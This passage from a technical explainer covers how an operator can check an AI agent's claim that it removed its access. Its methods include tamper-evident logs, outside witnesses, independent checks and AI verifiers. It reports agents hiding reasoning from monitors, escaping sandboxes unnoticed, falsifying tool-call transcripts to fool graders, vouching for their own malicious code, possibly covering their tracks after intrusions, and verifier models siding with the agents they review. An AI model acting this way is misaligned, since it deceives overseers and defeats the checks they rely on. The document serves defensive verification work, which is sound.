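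The evidence since then supports the second warning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December findings, conclude that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected. 凤凰网 gives several of the results:

- Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes.
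- Recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.
- In OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that a monitor was watching.

AISI has no figures on how often models leave things out of their reasoning without being told to. But OpenAI expects the trend to continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better basic training and some design changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing, while reinforcement learning can increase its control over what it writes.

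Monitoring only an agent's actions is no substitute for truthful self-reports. AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's 3.1%, because AISI measured what the model could do when told to try, using a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. Even then, the model refused in 64% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complex actions.

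AISI still considers monitoring useful, mainly for misconduct that is hard to hide or that takes long reasoning to carry out. A false report of revocation is easy to hide and takes little reasoning, since the agent only has to leave one line out of a list. The reasoning from the final session may therefore contain little evidence of any concealment. Reasoning from earlier sessions is probably more useful to the operator. When the agent created its second key to run two jobs at once, it had no reason to hide the plan and may well have written it down.

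## Audit logs the agent cannot alter

The reasoning that an agent wrote down when it created a second key is part of its transcript, the record of messages, reasoning and tool calls that the software running the agent keeps. The operator may also have the agent's self-report, and an audit log from the cloud provider. An audit log is a record of actions written by the system acted upon. People often call all three "the logs", but they have different authors and can be wrong in different ways. Suppose the build-server agent says that it deleted its second key:

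| Record | Who writes it | What it contains | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The agent | "I deleted the second key" | The agent may be mistaken or lying |
| Transcript | The software that runs the agent | The agent's command and the reply that came back | The command may have gone to the wrong account, or the recorded reply may be false |
| Audit log | The cloud provider | The request, the key it named, the credential that sent it, the time and the result | It covers only requests that reached this provider |

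The transcript is the best place to find out why the agent did something, which the cloud provider's log can't show. But it covers only what the agent did through its tools. If the nightly job uses the second key while no agent is running, the transcript won't show it, but the provider's log should.

Transcripts can also be incomplete. Most of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied after the break-in at Hugging Face lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' virtual computers had been restarting. The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions. An operator with transcripts like these would struggle to tell whether the agent obtained its last token before or after somebody revoked the key.

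### What makes a log evidence of revocation

A log counts as evidence that a credential was revoked only if the issuer writes it. If the agent's own clean-up script adds the line "key deleted" to a file, that line is still a self-report. The entry also needs to record both the request and its result, since a provider may refuse a request to delete a key.

The entry should also show who acted. If an agent works under an engineer's account, the provider's log records the agent's actions as the engineer's. Robinson (2026), in *Microsoft spotlights agent identity preview in a week of government scrutiny*, describes a Microsoft preview that gives agents running on employees' computers their own identities, so a company can see which agent asked for access.

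The log must also be somewhere the agent can't write. This is awkward on the build servers, because the agent maintains them and can probably change any file there, including the local logs. So the servers have to send each entry, as soon as they write it, to a machine where the agent has no account. Tidwell, in *How to set up your reasoning forensics black box*, recommends isolated storage where each entry can be written once and then only read. He would open these records only for formal investigations and regulatory audits. That seems too strict here, because somebody needs to read them at the end of every project.

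Wijk and colleagues didn't have such storage when they studied the agents' message board. The board was inside OpenAI's package service, where the agents could write. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a week after agents had gained administrator rights on the service. The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw one succeed. They thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board, but couldn't rule it out.

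Then there is coverage. A log is evidence about a credential only if it covers every route by which someone could use or restore it, and for the build-server agent no single log does:

| What has to go | Where its removal should appear | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The original key and the second key | The cloud provider's log | Later use of tokens already obtained with the keys, if the services that accept them keep separate logs |
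| The nightly job | The build server's system log | Anything the agent changed before the entry left the server |
| The partner's authorisation | The partner's log | Possibly everything, unless the partner agrees to share it |
| The token in the notes file | The log of whoever issued the token | The copying itself, which the issuer never sees |

Even an issuer's log can miss a credential, because tokens made with a stolen signing key appear only in the logs of the services that accept them. Cloud providers usually log changes to accounts automatically, but may log every file read only if the operator has turned on that option beforehand.

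Two records with different authors can be compared to estimate how much each one misses. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An operator could likewise sample the provider's entries for the agent's keys and search the transcripts for the matching actions. An entry with no match would suggest that something other than the agent's own sessions is using the key, such as the nightly job or a copy nobody had listed.

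### Exporting the logs before deleting anything

When an agent cleans up, it can destroy the evidence that the operator needs to check the clean-up. Deleting a virtual machine also deletes its local logs, its job schedule and the agent's notes, which may contain the only mention of the partner's service. NHI Management Group, an industry training group, warns against blanket deletion of agents' records for this reason, and recommends setting a policy on which records to keep, for how long and for what purpose.

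The operator should therefore export the logs before deleting machines, accounts and files. In an emergency, the operator can usually revoke access first, because disabling a key or revoking a token doesn't normally remove log entries. OpenAI preserved the package service's storage before replacing the service in July, and its link to the Hugging Face break-in came from other files that responders had preserved before removing them.

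Exporting the agent's notes also copies the token in them, so the operator has to protect the export until the issuer revokes the token.

Logs can disappear even if nobody deletes them. According to Robinson, sign-in and audit logs for Microsoft's agent identities expire in 7 to 30 days unless the customer exports them. If the build-server agent created its second key on day 4 and the logs lasted seven days, the entry would be gone by day 11, ten days before the project closed. With a 30-day limit, the entry would last until day 34. Setting up the export on the first day is safer than relying on someone to remember it when the project closes.

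### A chain of four entries

Write-once storage protects a log only if the people and software running the storage can be trusted. Tamper-evident logging detects changes without requiring that trust. It uses a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short value called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash under a modern function such as SHA-256.

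In a hash chain, each hash covers both the new entry and the hash before it. If *e*ₙ is the *n*th entry and *H* the hash function, then:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

No hash comes before the first one, so it covers only the first entry. Here is a chain for the build-server agent's two cloud keys, A and B. The four-character hashes are invented, and real SHA-256 hashes have 64 characters.

| Entry | Event | What the hash covers | Hash |
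|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 1, 09:00: operator creates key A | Entry 1 | 3f9a |
| 2 | Day 4, 14:20: agent creates key B | 3f9a and entry 2 | b71c |
| 3 | Day 21, 16:05: agent disables key B | b71c and entry 3 | 08e4 |
| 4 | Day 21, 16:10: operator deletes key A | 08e4 and entry 4 | d5a2 |

Suppose someone changes "disables" to "deletes" in the third entry, so that the log agrees with a report of "all removed". The difference matters because disabling is reversible. A reader checks the log by recalculating every hash from the beginning, and what the reader finds depends on how thorough the forger was:

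1. If the forger changed only the text, the third entry now gives the hash 6c30, while the log still has 08e4. The check fails at entry 3.
2. If the forger also replaced 08e4 with 6c30, entry 3 passes. But the fourth hash has to cover 6c30 now, which gives 91f7, and the log still has d5a2. The check fails at entry 4.
3. If the forger replaced d5a2 with 91f7 as well, every entry passes, and the log is consistent and false.

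So the chain on its own catches a forger only if they fail to recalculate all the later hashes. Recalculating them is little work, since an ordinary computer can do a million hashes in about a second. Removing entries from the end is even easier, because the first three entries still form a valid chain without entry 4.

### Why someone outside must hold the latest hash

The forger in the third case can't change a hash that somebody else has already stored. A witness is a person or system that keeps the latest hash and the number of entries, out of reach of anyone who can write to the log. If the witness has recorded "4 entries, d5a2" and the log now ends in 91f7, somebody has rewritten it. If the log has only three entries, somebody has cut it short.

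Controlled Agency's newsletter issue *Can You Prove Your Log Wasn’t Edited?* describes halo-record, an open-source project that combines a hash chain with an outside witness to catch a complete rewrite as well as a single edit. The newsletter's writer had independently built a tool with the same design. He also quotes another project's aim of an audit trail "the vendor runs but cannot edit".

The witness doesn't have to read the log or store much. One 32-byte hash an hour for three weeks comes to 504 hashes, or about 16 kilobytes. But a forger can still rewrite anything that happened since the last hash was sent. If the witness receives hashes at 16:00 and 17:00, the forger could change the third entry at 16:30 and recalculate the chain before the next hash is due. During a clean-up, sending the hash after every entry would be better.

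Where the hash is stored matters more than how it is sent. Emailing it to a colleague is enough if the agent has no access to the mailbox, but saving it in a second folder in the same cloud account doesn't protect it if the agent can write to both folders, either directly or with a key it left behind.

A witness can also protect outsiders against tampering by the operator. OpenAI assured Wijk and colleagues that the transcripts it gave them were unredacted, and they noticed no sign of redaction. If OpenAI had sent hashes of the transcripts to another organisation while the agents were running, the investigators could have checked for later changes themselves.

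### Checking one entry without reading the whole log

To check entry 3 against the latest hash of a chain, a reader needs every later entry, which is slow for a large log and may expose other people's activity. A Merkle tree avoids both problems by combining the hashes in pairs. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, uses a Merkle tree, as specified in RFC 9162 (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021). *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a similar tree for logs in general.

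For the four entries above, the log first hashes each entry separately to get *a*₁ to *a*₄. It then combines them:

*b*₁ = *H*(*a*₁, *a*₂)

*b*₂ = *H*(*a*₃, *a*₄)

*r*₄ = *H*(*b*₁, *b*₂)

The last value, *r*₄, is the root, and it depends on every entry. The witness stores the root instead of the latest hash of a chain.

An inclusion proof shows that one entry is in the log. To prove that entry 3 is there, the log supplies two hashes, *a*₄ and *b*₁, so the reader doesn't need to see the other three entries. The reader hashes the text of entry 3 to get *a*₃, combines it with *a*₄ to get *b*₂, combines *b*₁ with *b*₂, and compares the result with the root that the witness holds. If someone has changed "disables" to "deletes" in the entry, the result won't match.

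Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes. Crosby and Wallach estimated that proving a random event was in a log of 80 million events could take 800 megabytes of data with an ordinary chain, whereas their tree did it with 3 kilobytes.

A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown since the witness last looked. Suppose the log adds a fifth and a sixth entry. It combines their hashes into *b*₃, and the new root is:

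*r*₆ = *H*(*r*₄, *b*₃)

The log sends *b*₃ to the witness, who combines it with the old root and checks that the result is *r*₆. If someone had changed the third entry in the meantime, the new root would no longer be built from *r*₄, and no one could feasibly find a value of *b*₃ that passed the check. For other numbers of entries, the proof takes a few more hashes, which the witness uses to rebuild both roots.

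Before hashing, RFC 9162 puts a 0 in front of each entry and a 1 in front of each pair of hashes. Without these prefixes, somebody could present a pair of hashes as an entry, and the proof would still work.

Whoever runs the log could defeat a lone witness by keeping two trees, one in which the agent disabled key B and one in which it deleted the key, and showing each to a different reader. Both trees would give valid proofs, so the deception would go unnoticed until someone compared their roots. Auditors and the operator therefore need to consult the same witness, or several witnesses need to compare the roots they hold.

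Inclusion proofs also help less with completeness than with correctness. They can prove that the deletion of key B is in the log, but the operator also wants to know that the log records no third key. Reading every entry would settle that. Crosby and Wallach offer a quicker method that labels each branch of the tree with a summary of the entries below it, such as whether any of them creates a credential, and includes the labels in the hashes. When the operator requests all entries that create credentials, the log returns them and proves that every branch it skipped has the label "none". A wrong label could still hide an entry, so somebody has to check the labels against the entries at some point.

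### False when written, or never written

These safeguards show that nobody changed or removed an entry after the witness received its hash, but not that the entry was true. If a software fault had made the provider write "deletes" when the agent had only disabled key B, the chain would have protected the false entry like any other.

An accurate record of a deletion can also mislead, because it gives only the time of the revocation. Access can last until the change has propagated.

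Hash chains, signatures and numbered entries can't reveal an event that nobody logged. If the log adds a routine entry every minute, a 15-minute gap shows that logging had stopped. But the routine entries wouldn't reveal that a working log didn't cover the service where the agent created a key.

### Altered transcripts at OpenAI

Two reports from August 2026 seem to disagree about whether agents can falsify records of their own work. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%) that agents had made the recorded tool calls differ from what had run. OpenAI stated that no attempt it had observed to manipulate these records affected the "logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see".

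Wijk and colleagues counted 96 transcripts with at least one false tool call. Every case they found was a small, obvious test. One agent, for example, appeared to print "REAL" and got "SPOOFTEST" back. The count is a minimum because they couldn't rule out subtler alterations or transcripts that agents had edited afterward, though they looked for both and found neither. They had also delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, and it made errors that they didn't catch for some time.

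This rate does not apply to agents in general, because OpenAI selected transcripts that showed signs of the intrusion or of contact with the message board. Tens of thousands of other agents ran in the same evaluations. The selected agents also had an unusual motive, since many wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. At least 20% expressed a clear interest in tampering.

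OpenAI staff reviewed past training and evaluation runs, found models trying to erase or alter their outputs and message logs, and asked whether this had changed what graders and monitors receive. According to both reports, the agents were trying to fool automated scoring. OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers, and Wijk and colleagues found none in the reasoning they saw. This is only mildly reassuring for self-revocation, where the agent knows that a person will probably read the result.

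OpenAI's statement doesn't specify which logs it refers to, so it is unclear whether the findings conflict. Both can be true if graders and monitors receive a separate record, but OpenAI's statement is hard to defend if they normally receive the same transcripts that the investigators did. OpenAI drew partly on the outside investigation for its own report, so it probably knew about the altered transcripts. Which record graders and monitors receive hardly mattered in these evaluations, because the scorer did not read transcripts and OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitor.

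The statement might also use "affected" in a narrow sense. A transcript that accurately records a false output is intact as a file, even though its content is wrong. A hash chain would support that reading, since all 96 transcripts would have passed the check because, as far as anyone knows, the falsehood was there from the start.

The finding by Wijk and colleagues is the more useful of the two for operators, because they would read the transcript. If the transcript contains a command to delete key B and a success message, the operator should look for the same deletion in the provider's log. An agent that falsified its transcript would need separate access to that log to make the two agree. The agents' written reasoning is also worth keeping because, according to OpenAI, the models were highly explicit in it about their attempts to deceive.

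### Erased or expired

Sometimes a record is gone and it is hard to establish why. The security company Asymmetric Security met this problem when it spent 48 hours investigating what OpenAI's agents had done on Australian government websites and elsewhere between March and September 2026. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) used only public data, such as web archives and a website-scanning service's published reports. The investigators could work without OpenAI's help because those records came from outside services, not from the agents.

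They found that some of the methods the agents used to reach websites had left records "erased or inaccessible", so they could not rule out access to sensitive information from public data alone. They also saw requests for files that might have exposed non-public details of a climate website, but no evidence that the requests succeeded.

*Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives two examples of actions that made records hard to find. The agents opened private accounts with a website analytics service, which concealed their searches, and created temporary mailboxes, one of which was set to delete itself after 48 hours. Despite the headline, the article reports that Asymmetric could not determine whether the cover-up was deliberate. One of the company's founders called it "possible", according to *OpenAI software attempted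 to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026), which adds that no outside expert had confirmed the findings.

An agent could have chosen a temporary mailbox for convenience, just to open an account, since these mailboxes can receive the verification emails that many websites send to new users. Its messages would have disappeared on the same schedule as those of an agent using a mailbox to hide something. People can also remove messages during routine cleanup. An administrator had removed one of the agents' wiki messages that Majid and colleagues examined, and they read it in a preserved copy.

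OpenAI's transcripts might settle the matter if an agent wrote down why it chose a mailbox that deletes itself. The companies that ran the mailboxes might also know whether a timer or a request removed the messages. Investigators with only public data had neither the transcripts nor the companies' information.

An operator can avoid some of this uncertainty by writing down, before the project starts, how long each log keeps its entries. If the provider keeps them for 30 days and the entry for the second key is missing on day 21, expiry can't be the reason. The log can also keep the hash of an entry after its text has expired, so the chain or tree still passes its checks and the gap stays visible. Crosby and Wallach describe a log that drops old entries under an agreed rule and can produce a proof that it dropped no others.

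## Independent verification that no access remains

From a log, the operator can learn that somebody deleted a key. To learn whether the key still works, and whether there are others, somebody has to examine the systems as they are now. The less that examination depends on the agent, the more it is worth. It can depend on the agent in three ways:

- Who checks. The checker may be the agent itself, a copy of it, or somebody who would prefer to find nothing.
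- By what route. The check may pass through an account, a tool or a machine that the agent could have changed.
- With what information. The checker may have learned what to look for from the agent.

Who does the checking is one of three criteria, but people tend to think only of that one. In AISI's hacking exercise, an agent used a second account to vouch for its own malicious code and called this "independent verification". The agent was checking itself, which is enough to disqualify the check. An honest outside auditor can still fail the other two criteria, as the table shows for the build servers.

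| Check | Who checks | Route | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent rereads its notes | The agent | The agent's tools | The agent's notes |
| A second agent on the same model works from those notes | A near copy | Its own account | The agent's notes |
| An auditor tests every item on the agent's list | Independent | Independent | The agent's list |
| An engineer logs in to a build server and lists its scheduled jobs | Independent | Software that the agent maintained | Independent |
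| An engineer lists the keys at the cloud provider from a separate account | Independent | Independent | Independent, but only for this provider |

Investigations are usually only partly independent. When Wijk and colleagues studied the Hugging Face break-in, they took no payment from OpenAI, but they accepted free computing credits and let the company redact non-public information. They also had to request data from OpenAI because they couldn't retrieve it from the company's systems directly. OpenAI chose the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which finds only agents whose traces someone already recognises. After the investigators pointed out how incomplete the data was, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts found with a simple search for the message board's location, some of which overlapped with the first set. The investigators still depended on OpenAI for data,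 but they had much better information than at the start.

### Why a machine can't vouch for itself

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), a Turing Award lecture, presents the best-known argument against checking a system only from inside. The argument concerns compilers, the programs that translate the source code people write into instructions a machine can run.

Thompson described altering a compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, that program would also accept a password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed the alteration, so he described a second one that made the compiler reinsert both whenever it compiled its own source. Once he had built a compiler containing both alterations, he could delete them from the source. A careful reader would then find nothing wrong in the source of the login program or the compiler, and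 Thompson could still log in.

Reading a program's source code is not enough to verify what the program does if the tool that builds it has been altered. Listing the scheduled jobs on a build server presents a similar problem, because an operator who runs the command there relies on software that the agent has maintained for three weeks.

Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you did not totally create yourself, and added that tampering is harder to detect the deeper in the machine it is. Taken literally, this would rule out verification, because nobody writes their own compiler, operating system and chip instructions. But he showed only that the attack is possible, and an agent that forgot a nightly job has probably not tampered with the command that lists it.

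An operator who doubts the tools on a machine can't settle the doubt with those tools' output, and needs a second tool that somebody would have had to alter separately. Programmers can defend against Thompson's attack this way. They compile the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, use the result to compile the same source again, and compare the output with the suspect compiler. To escape detection, an attacker would have had to alter both compilers in matching ways.

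### Inside and outside views

Rootkits are programs that hide an intruder's files or activity from the operating system's own listings. *Detecting Stealth Software with Strider GhostBuster* (Wang, Beck and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to detect them by looking for what they hide. The researchers listed the files on a Windows computer in the ordinary way, restarted the computer from a clean CD, and listed the files on the same disk again. The rootkit was not running during the second listing, so it could not interfere. If a file appeared only in the second list, something had probably hidden it. The researchers tried this on ten programs that used six hiding techniques between them, and did not need to know which technique each program used.

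The researchers also built a version that runs entirely inside the suspect system and compares the ordinary listing with a direct reading of the disk's index. It took between 30 seconds and 7 minutes on seven of their eight computers, and a company could run it every day on thousands of machines. However, a hidden program with enough rights could interfere with it. The outside version typically added 1.5 to 3 minutes for the restart, but the researchers expected people to use it rarely, or once they suspected something.

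If the build server is a virtual machine, the operator can copy its disk and read it on another computer, which serves the same purpose as the clean CD. The operator can also check the cloud provider's list of keys, which is kept outside the server. Even if an agent deletes its own copy of a key and every mention of it on the server, the key will still be on that list.

Checking from outside has two drawbacks. Running programs disappear at a restart unless somebody has saved the machine's memory first. Jiang, Wang and Xu, who worked on detecting malware in virtual machines, also point out that a checker outside the machine is harder to tamper with but loses the meaning that the system gives its data. For example, one command on the running server lists a scheduled job with its timetable and the account it uses, while on the copied disk the same job is a line in one of hundreds of thousands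 of files. The operator therefore needs to inspect both the running server and the copied disk.

Most of what an agent leaves behind isn't hidden. The nightly job, for example, would appear in both views, so comparing them wouldn't reveal it. Wang and colleagues distinguish their method from the more common one, which compares a system with an earlier record of itself. The more common method catches anything new, hidden or not, but it also flags many legitimate changes.

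Comparing whole disks would be close to useless on a build server, where thousands of files may change in a day. The lists of keys, accounts, scheduled jobs and authorised applications are much shorter and seldom change. If the operator saved these lists before the agent started, comparing them with the current ones on day 21 might take a few minutes, and both the second key and the nightly job would stand out. Without the earlier lists, somebody has to work out who created each item and why.

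### A procedure for the build servers

When the three-week project ends, the operator could check whether the list of removed access is correct and complete. A step tests correctness if it can show that something listed as removed is still there, and completeness if it can find something missing from the list.

| Step | What the operator does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the agent and preserves its state | Nothing yet, but later steps need the evidence |
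| 2 | Lists the agent's credentials from the issuers' side | Completeness |
| 3 | Asks the agent for its own list and compares the two | Completeness |
| 4 | Revokes everything on either list | Nothing |
| 5 | Checks that services refuse each old credential | Correctness |
| 6 | Rebuilds the servers, if the stakes justify it | Nothing, but it can remove leftovers that nobody listed |
| 7 | Watches for later use | Both, slowly |

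To pause the agent, the operator stops its software from calling the model but keeps the session, notes and transcript. Ending the session would lose anything the agent had not written down. The pause doesn't affect the nightly job, so the operator has to suspend that separately once somebody has found it. The operator also copies the servers' disks and memory. If there is any sign of misuse, the operator should revoke access first.

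The operator checks the systems that issued the credentials before asking the agent anything, so that the agent's answer doesn't shape the search. For each account the agent could use, the operator lists the keys, service accounts and authorisations, including disabled ones. Google Cloud has a tool that shows when each service account and key was last used to call a Google API. If a key was used at 02:00 while the agent was idle, a scheduled job may be using it.

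Working out which issuers to check with is harder. The operator can start with the systems that the original key could reach, then search the network's records of outgoing connections. Those records should include connections to the partner's service, whether or not the agent remembers it.

The operator resumes the agent only after that, with read-only tools, and asks it to list every credential it created, received or copied. The operator should not show the agent the issuers' list, because the agent could repeat it.

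Suppose the operator skipped the network records and found only the two cloud keys and the nightly job. The agent lists these three items and the partner's authorisation. The operator should now search the partner's service for anything connected with the agent, not just the authorisation it mentioned, because nobody has looked there yet. The token in the notes file is on neither list, but a plain text search of the preserved notes for strings shaped like tokens would probably find it. If the agent had also forgotten the partner's authorisation, the two lists would have matched even though both were incomplete.

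The operator can therefore use the agent's list to add items and places to the search, but not to justify ending the search, however honest the agent seems.

Items that appear only on the issuers' list need care too, because the agent may have forgotten or hidden them, or they may belong to a colleague. Google Cloud recommends contacting the owner of an affected resource, and a short message causes less trouble than breaking someone else's work.

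The operator then logs in with an account the agent has never used and revokes the credentials, starting with any that can create new access. Ideally, a different person runs the tests afterwards.

A refused request is evidence that revocation worked only if the same request would have succeeded with a valid key. The tester should therefore try each credential before the operator revokes it, using a harmless request such as looking up the account it belongs to. After the propagation delay, the tester repeats the request several times and also sends it with one of the operator's own valid keys. If the service refuses the valid key too, the network or the test may be at fault. Many issuers display a key's secret part only once, when they create the key. If no copy survives, the tester has to rely on the issuer's record of the key's status.

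The same approach works for software flaws. After the July incident, OpenAI worked with JFrog, which makes the package service the agents had exploited, to reproduce the flaws and validate the patches. If testers have already made an attack work on the old version, its failure on the patched version is better evidence that the flaw is fixed.

Monitoring for continued access takes the longest of these checks. The operator sets an alert for any attempt to use an old key, including refused attempts, because an attempt means that a copy of the key still exists or a forgotten job is still running. To detect credentials that nobody has listed, the operator can watch for activity from unfamiliar accounts or when nobody was working.

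How much a quiet period proves depends on how often somebody or something would use the leftover. If uses come at random, on average once every *t* days, the chance of seeing none in *w* days is:

P(no use) = e^(−*w*/*t*)

A nightly job that still had access would be noticed within a day or two. A credential used about once a month has a 37% chance of going unnoticed for 30 days and a 5% chance of going unnoticed for 90. If somebody is keeping a key for later, a lack of activity is no evidence that access is gone.

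Decoys can make monitoring more sensitive. The Cloud Security Alliance's report on the break-in advises planting fake identities and credentials, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, a repost of an article from The Register. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use them, so any use is a strong sign of trouble. A fake key in the agent's old notes file would show whether someone or something was still taking keys from it.

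### How much two checks reduce the risk

In an earlier example, there was a 6.4% chance that some access remained after the agent reported "all removed". Suppose a check finds leftover access in 80% of the cases where it exists and never raises a false alarm. The table starts with 10,000 clean-ups. The agent reported success in 9,420 of them, and 600 of those reports were false.

| What the operator has | Cases that pass | Of these, access remains | Risk |
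|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report only | 9,420 | 600 | 6.4% |
| The report and one check that finds 80% | 8,940 | 120 | 1.3% |
| A second, independent check that finds 80% | 8,844 | 24 | 0.3% |
| A second check that finds 20% of what the first missed | 8,916 | 96 | 1.1% |
| A second, independent check that finds only 40% | 8,892 | 72 | 0.8% |

The last three rows each assume that both checks found nothing. In general, each check multiplies the odds of residual access by its miss rate:

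odds after both checks = odds before × *m*₁ × *m*₂

Here *m*₁ is the share of leftovers that the first check misses, and *m*₂ is the share of those that the second check also misses. If the checks are independent, the second check misses the same share of these leftovers as of any others, so *m*₂ is 20%. If the checks share a blind spot, *m*₂ is higher (80% in the fourth row), even though the second check may look just as good when tested alone.

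Two engineers who both start from the company's registry and list the keys at the cloud provider will usually find the same things, and neither will check the partner's service. The last row shows that a much weaker check can be more useful than repeating a strong one if it misses different things. A text search of the notes file is crude, but it covers a place that no issuer can see.

Checks probably can't be completely independent in practice. Some leftover access is hard for anyone to find, so whatever one check misses tends to be harder than average for the next one to find. And if 10% of leftovers are in places that no check covers, 60 of the original 600 cases will remain however many checks the operator adds, and the risk can't fall below about 0.7%.

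The result also depends on the prior risk that access remains. For the build-server agent, a prior risk of 50% was more plausible, and the agent's report reduced it only to 38%. If two independent checks, each able to detect remaining access 80% of the time, both found nothing, the risk would fall to about 2.4%. If the second check could detect only 20% of what the first had missed, the risk would still be about 9%.

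The 80% is invented, and an operator who wants a real figure has to measure it. One way is to plant harmless leftovers and count how many the checker finds. If it finds 16 out of 20, the estimate is 80%, but with so few trials the true rate could be from about 56% to 94%. The estimate may also be too high, because real leftovers may be harder to find than the ones somebody thought to plant.

Another way is to have two people search separately and compare their results. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. Suppose that after a large project one person finds eight leftovers, the other finds six, and four are on both lists. The second person found half of the first person's list, so perhaps they found about half of everything, which would make the total 12. Together they have found ten, so about two are probably still missing. If the two search in similar ways, they may miss the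 same things, and then their lists will overlap more than independent lists would and the estimate will be too low.

### AI systems as verifiers

An agent can produce more text in three weeks than anyone will read, so the checker may well be another AI system. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises to examine about 1,300 transcripts. Many contained several million tokens, the word fragments that models process. A person reading at an ordinary speed would need around 250 hours to finish a transcript of five million tokens. The investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, often with their own sub-agents, to look for patterns and select passages for people to read. This used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. They considered a similar investigation in the same time completely infeasible without AI.

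Hugging Face's engineers also used AI to investigate the attack. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI agents analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would usually take days. The company first tried commercial models, but their providers' safety filters blocked material from a real attack. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, so none of the credentials in the records left the company. An operator who wants AI help with a clean-up could have the same problem and would do well to choose and test a model beforehand, as Hugging Face advises.

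AI verifiers may fail in the same ways as the agent they check, or may side with it. GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for about 5% of the activity it helped investigate. Wijk and colleagues report that one analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and did not always highlight what mattered, so checking their work was a large job.

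The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. The second agent shared the first one's bias and moved the result further from the truth. This is a single case, but it's what you would expect from two checkers that run on the same model.

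Deliberate deception by the verifier is harder to assess. The investigators noticed no lies in the analysis, but weren't confident they would have detected any. They also thought that reading so many transcripts of agents working together might have made collusion more salient to GPT-5.6 Sol. The method gave the model plenty of opportunity to protect the other agents.

A verifier from a different developer should reduce the risk of a shared motive and probably some shared errors, but many models learn from similar text and may still miss the same things. We can't infer how much this helps from Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2. The company chose the model because the others refused the material, and at the time it did not know which model had attacked it. Running two developers' models separately on the same transcripts and comparing what each finds, as with the two people above, would give a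 rough measure of the benefit.

Based on their own experience, Wijk and colleagues expect that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They are also less confident in their understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. It seems right to treat AI verification in general as worse than careful human reading but much better than leaving the transcripts unread.

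Investigators should treat an AI verifier's output the same way they treat the agent's list. If it reports that the agent registered with a partner's service in week two, someone can confirm this with the service in minutes, but a report of no further credentials isn't enough reason to stop searching.

Checking a method against known answers helps to show how far to trust its other results. The investigators tested their method for reconstructing the times of agents' actions on 20 tool calls whose exact times OpenAI had retrieved. They also knew that their count of 96 transcripts with false tool calls was too low, because they found several that the automated search behind it had missed, including one from the agent that started the main message board. An operator could add a few invented credentials to a copy of the transcripts and see whether the verifier reports them.

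On the build servers, it would be sensible to start with an ordinary search program that looks for strings shaped like keys in every file and transcript. The program has no motives and gives the same answer every time, but it can't recognise that a sentence such as "I have registered with the library's host" describes access. A model from another developer can read the transcripts for such sentences, and a person can check each one with the issuer.

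### Searching or rebuilding

A search can also fail because investigators can't identify what they find. At Hugging Face, the agents had left code from their hacking exercise across the company's systems, and it closely resembled rootkit code. According to the article that Red Sky Alliance reposted, staff struggled to tell the two apart, so they rebuilt any system they were unsure about. They rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean images, which are saved copies of the software a machine starts with.

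Rebuilding a machine removes the need to decide what each file is for. It can also reduce the risk further when every search has found nothing. But it causes downtime, requires restoring legitimate settings, and destroys evidence unless somebody has copied the old disks.

How long a search for leftover access takes depends on how long the agent worked and how many places it could reach. A search takes minutes for one token in a test account but could take days after three weeks of work across several systems. The last leftovers take the longest to find because each further search turns up less.

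Rebuilding removes only what is on the rebuilt machines. Rebuilding the build servers would end the nightly job and erase the notes file if the agent kept it there. The two cloud keys and the partner's authorisation would still work, as would the token if anyone had another copy. The operator has to revoke these at their issuers whether or not it rebuilds the machines. This is why Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials as well as rebuilding machines, and began replacing others as a precaution.

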